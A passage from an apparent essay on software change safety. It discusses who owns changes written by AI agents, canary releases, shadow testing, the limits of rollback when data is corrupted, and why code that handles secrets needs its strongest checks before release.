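LLVM is clearest about who must explain a faulty change. Meta is less clear about who must explain one that an agent wrote and no person read. A company that adopts a system like Meta's could name an owner for each runbook, who would be responsible for every change the runbook produces.

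### Staged release and rollback

Some faults will pass every check, so careful teams deploy a change gradually. At Meta, a change normally goes first to a small share of users or machines, which is called a canary release, and then to larger groups in stages. Engineers watch for errors and slowdowns and can roll the change back.

A canary limits the damage from a common fault but may not reveal a rare one. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the candidate. If the candidate fails on one request in 1,000, about 100 requests fail on the first day instead of 10,000, and engineers will probably notice. If it fails on one in a million, the canary has less than a 10% chance of producing even one failure that day. At full release, the same fault causes about ten failures a day.

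A wrong total is also harder to detect through monitoring than a crash, because it looks like any other total. Since the original program still exists, a team can run both versions on real requests, send users only the original's answers, and record any differences. This works well for a pure function. It uses more processor time, and it needs care if the program writes to a database or sends messages, because the two copies might do so twice.

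In Paraspatki's trial, authors could clear a high-risk warning by adding a plan for safe rollback instead of obtaining an expert's approval. That is reasonable if engineers will notice the likely fault and can reverse it. In the inequality, the plan reduces L.

Rollback reduces L much less if the fault corrupts data. The wrong records, like the weather station's false zeros, stay in place after a rollback, and other programs may already have copied them. A backup helps only if it predates the fault, and restoring it discards the correct changes people have made since. If the fault goes unnoticed for longer than the company keeps its backups, every backup may contain wrong records. Rollback can also fail outright if the candidate stores data in a new format the original cannot read.

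A leaked secret is worse. If every server uses the same cryptographic key, an attacker who recovers it from the 1% of machines running the candidate also has the key for the other 99%. Purnal's timing attack on ML-KEM took about ten minutes, less time than most release stages. Engineers can replace the key, but they cannot take back anything the attacker has already read with it. Changes to code that handles secrets or writes permanent records therefore need their strongest checks, including any human reading, before the first canary starts.
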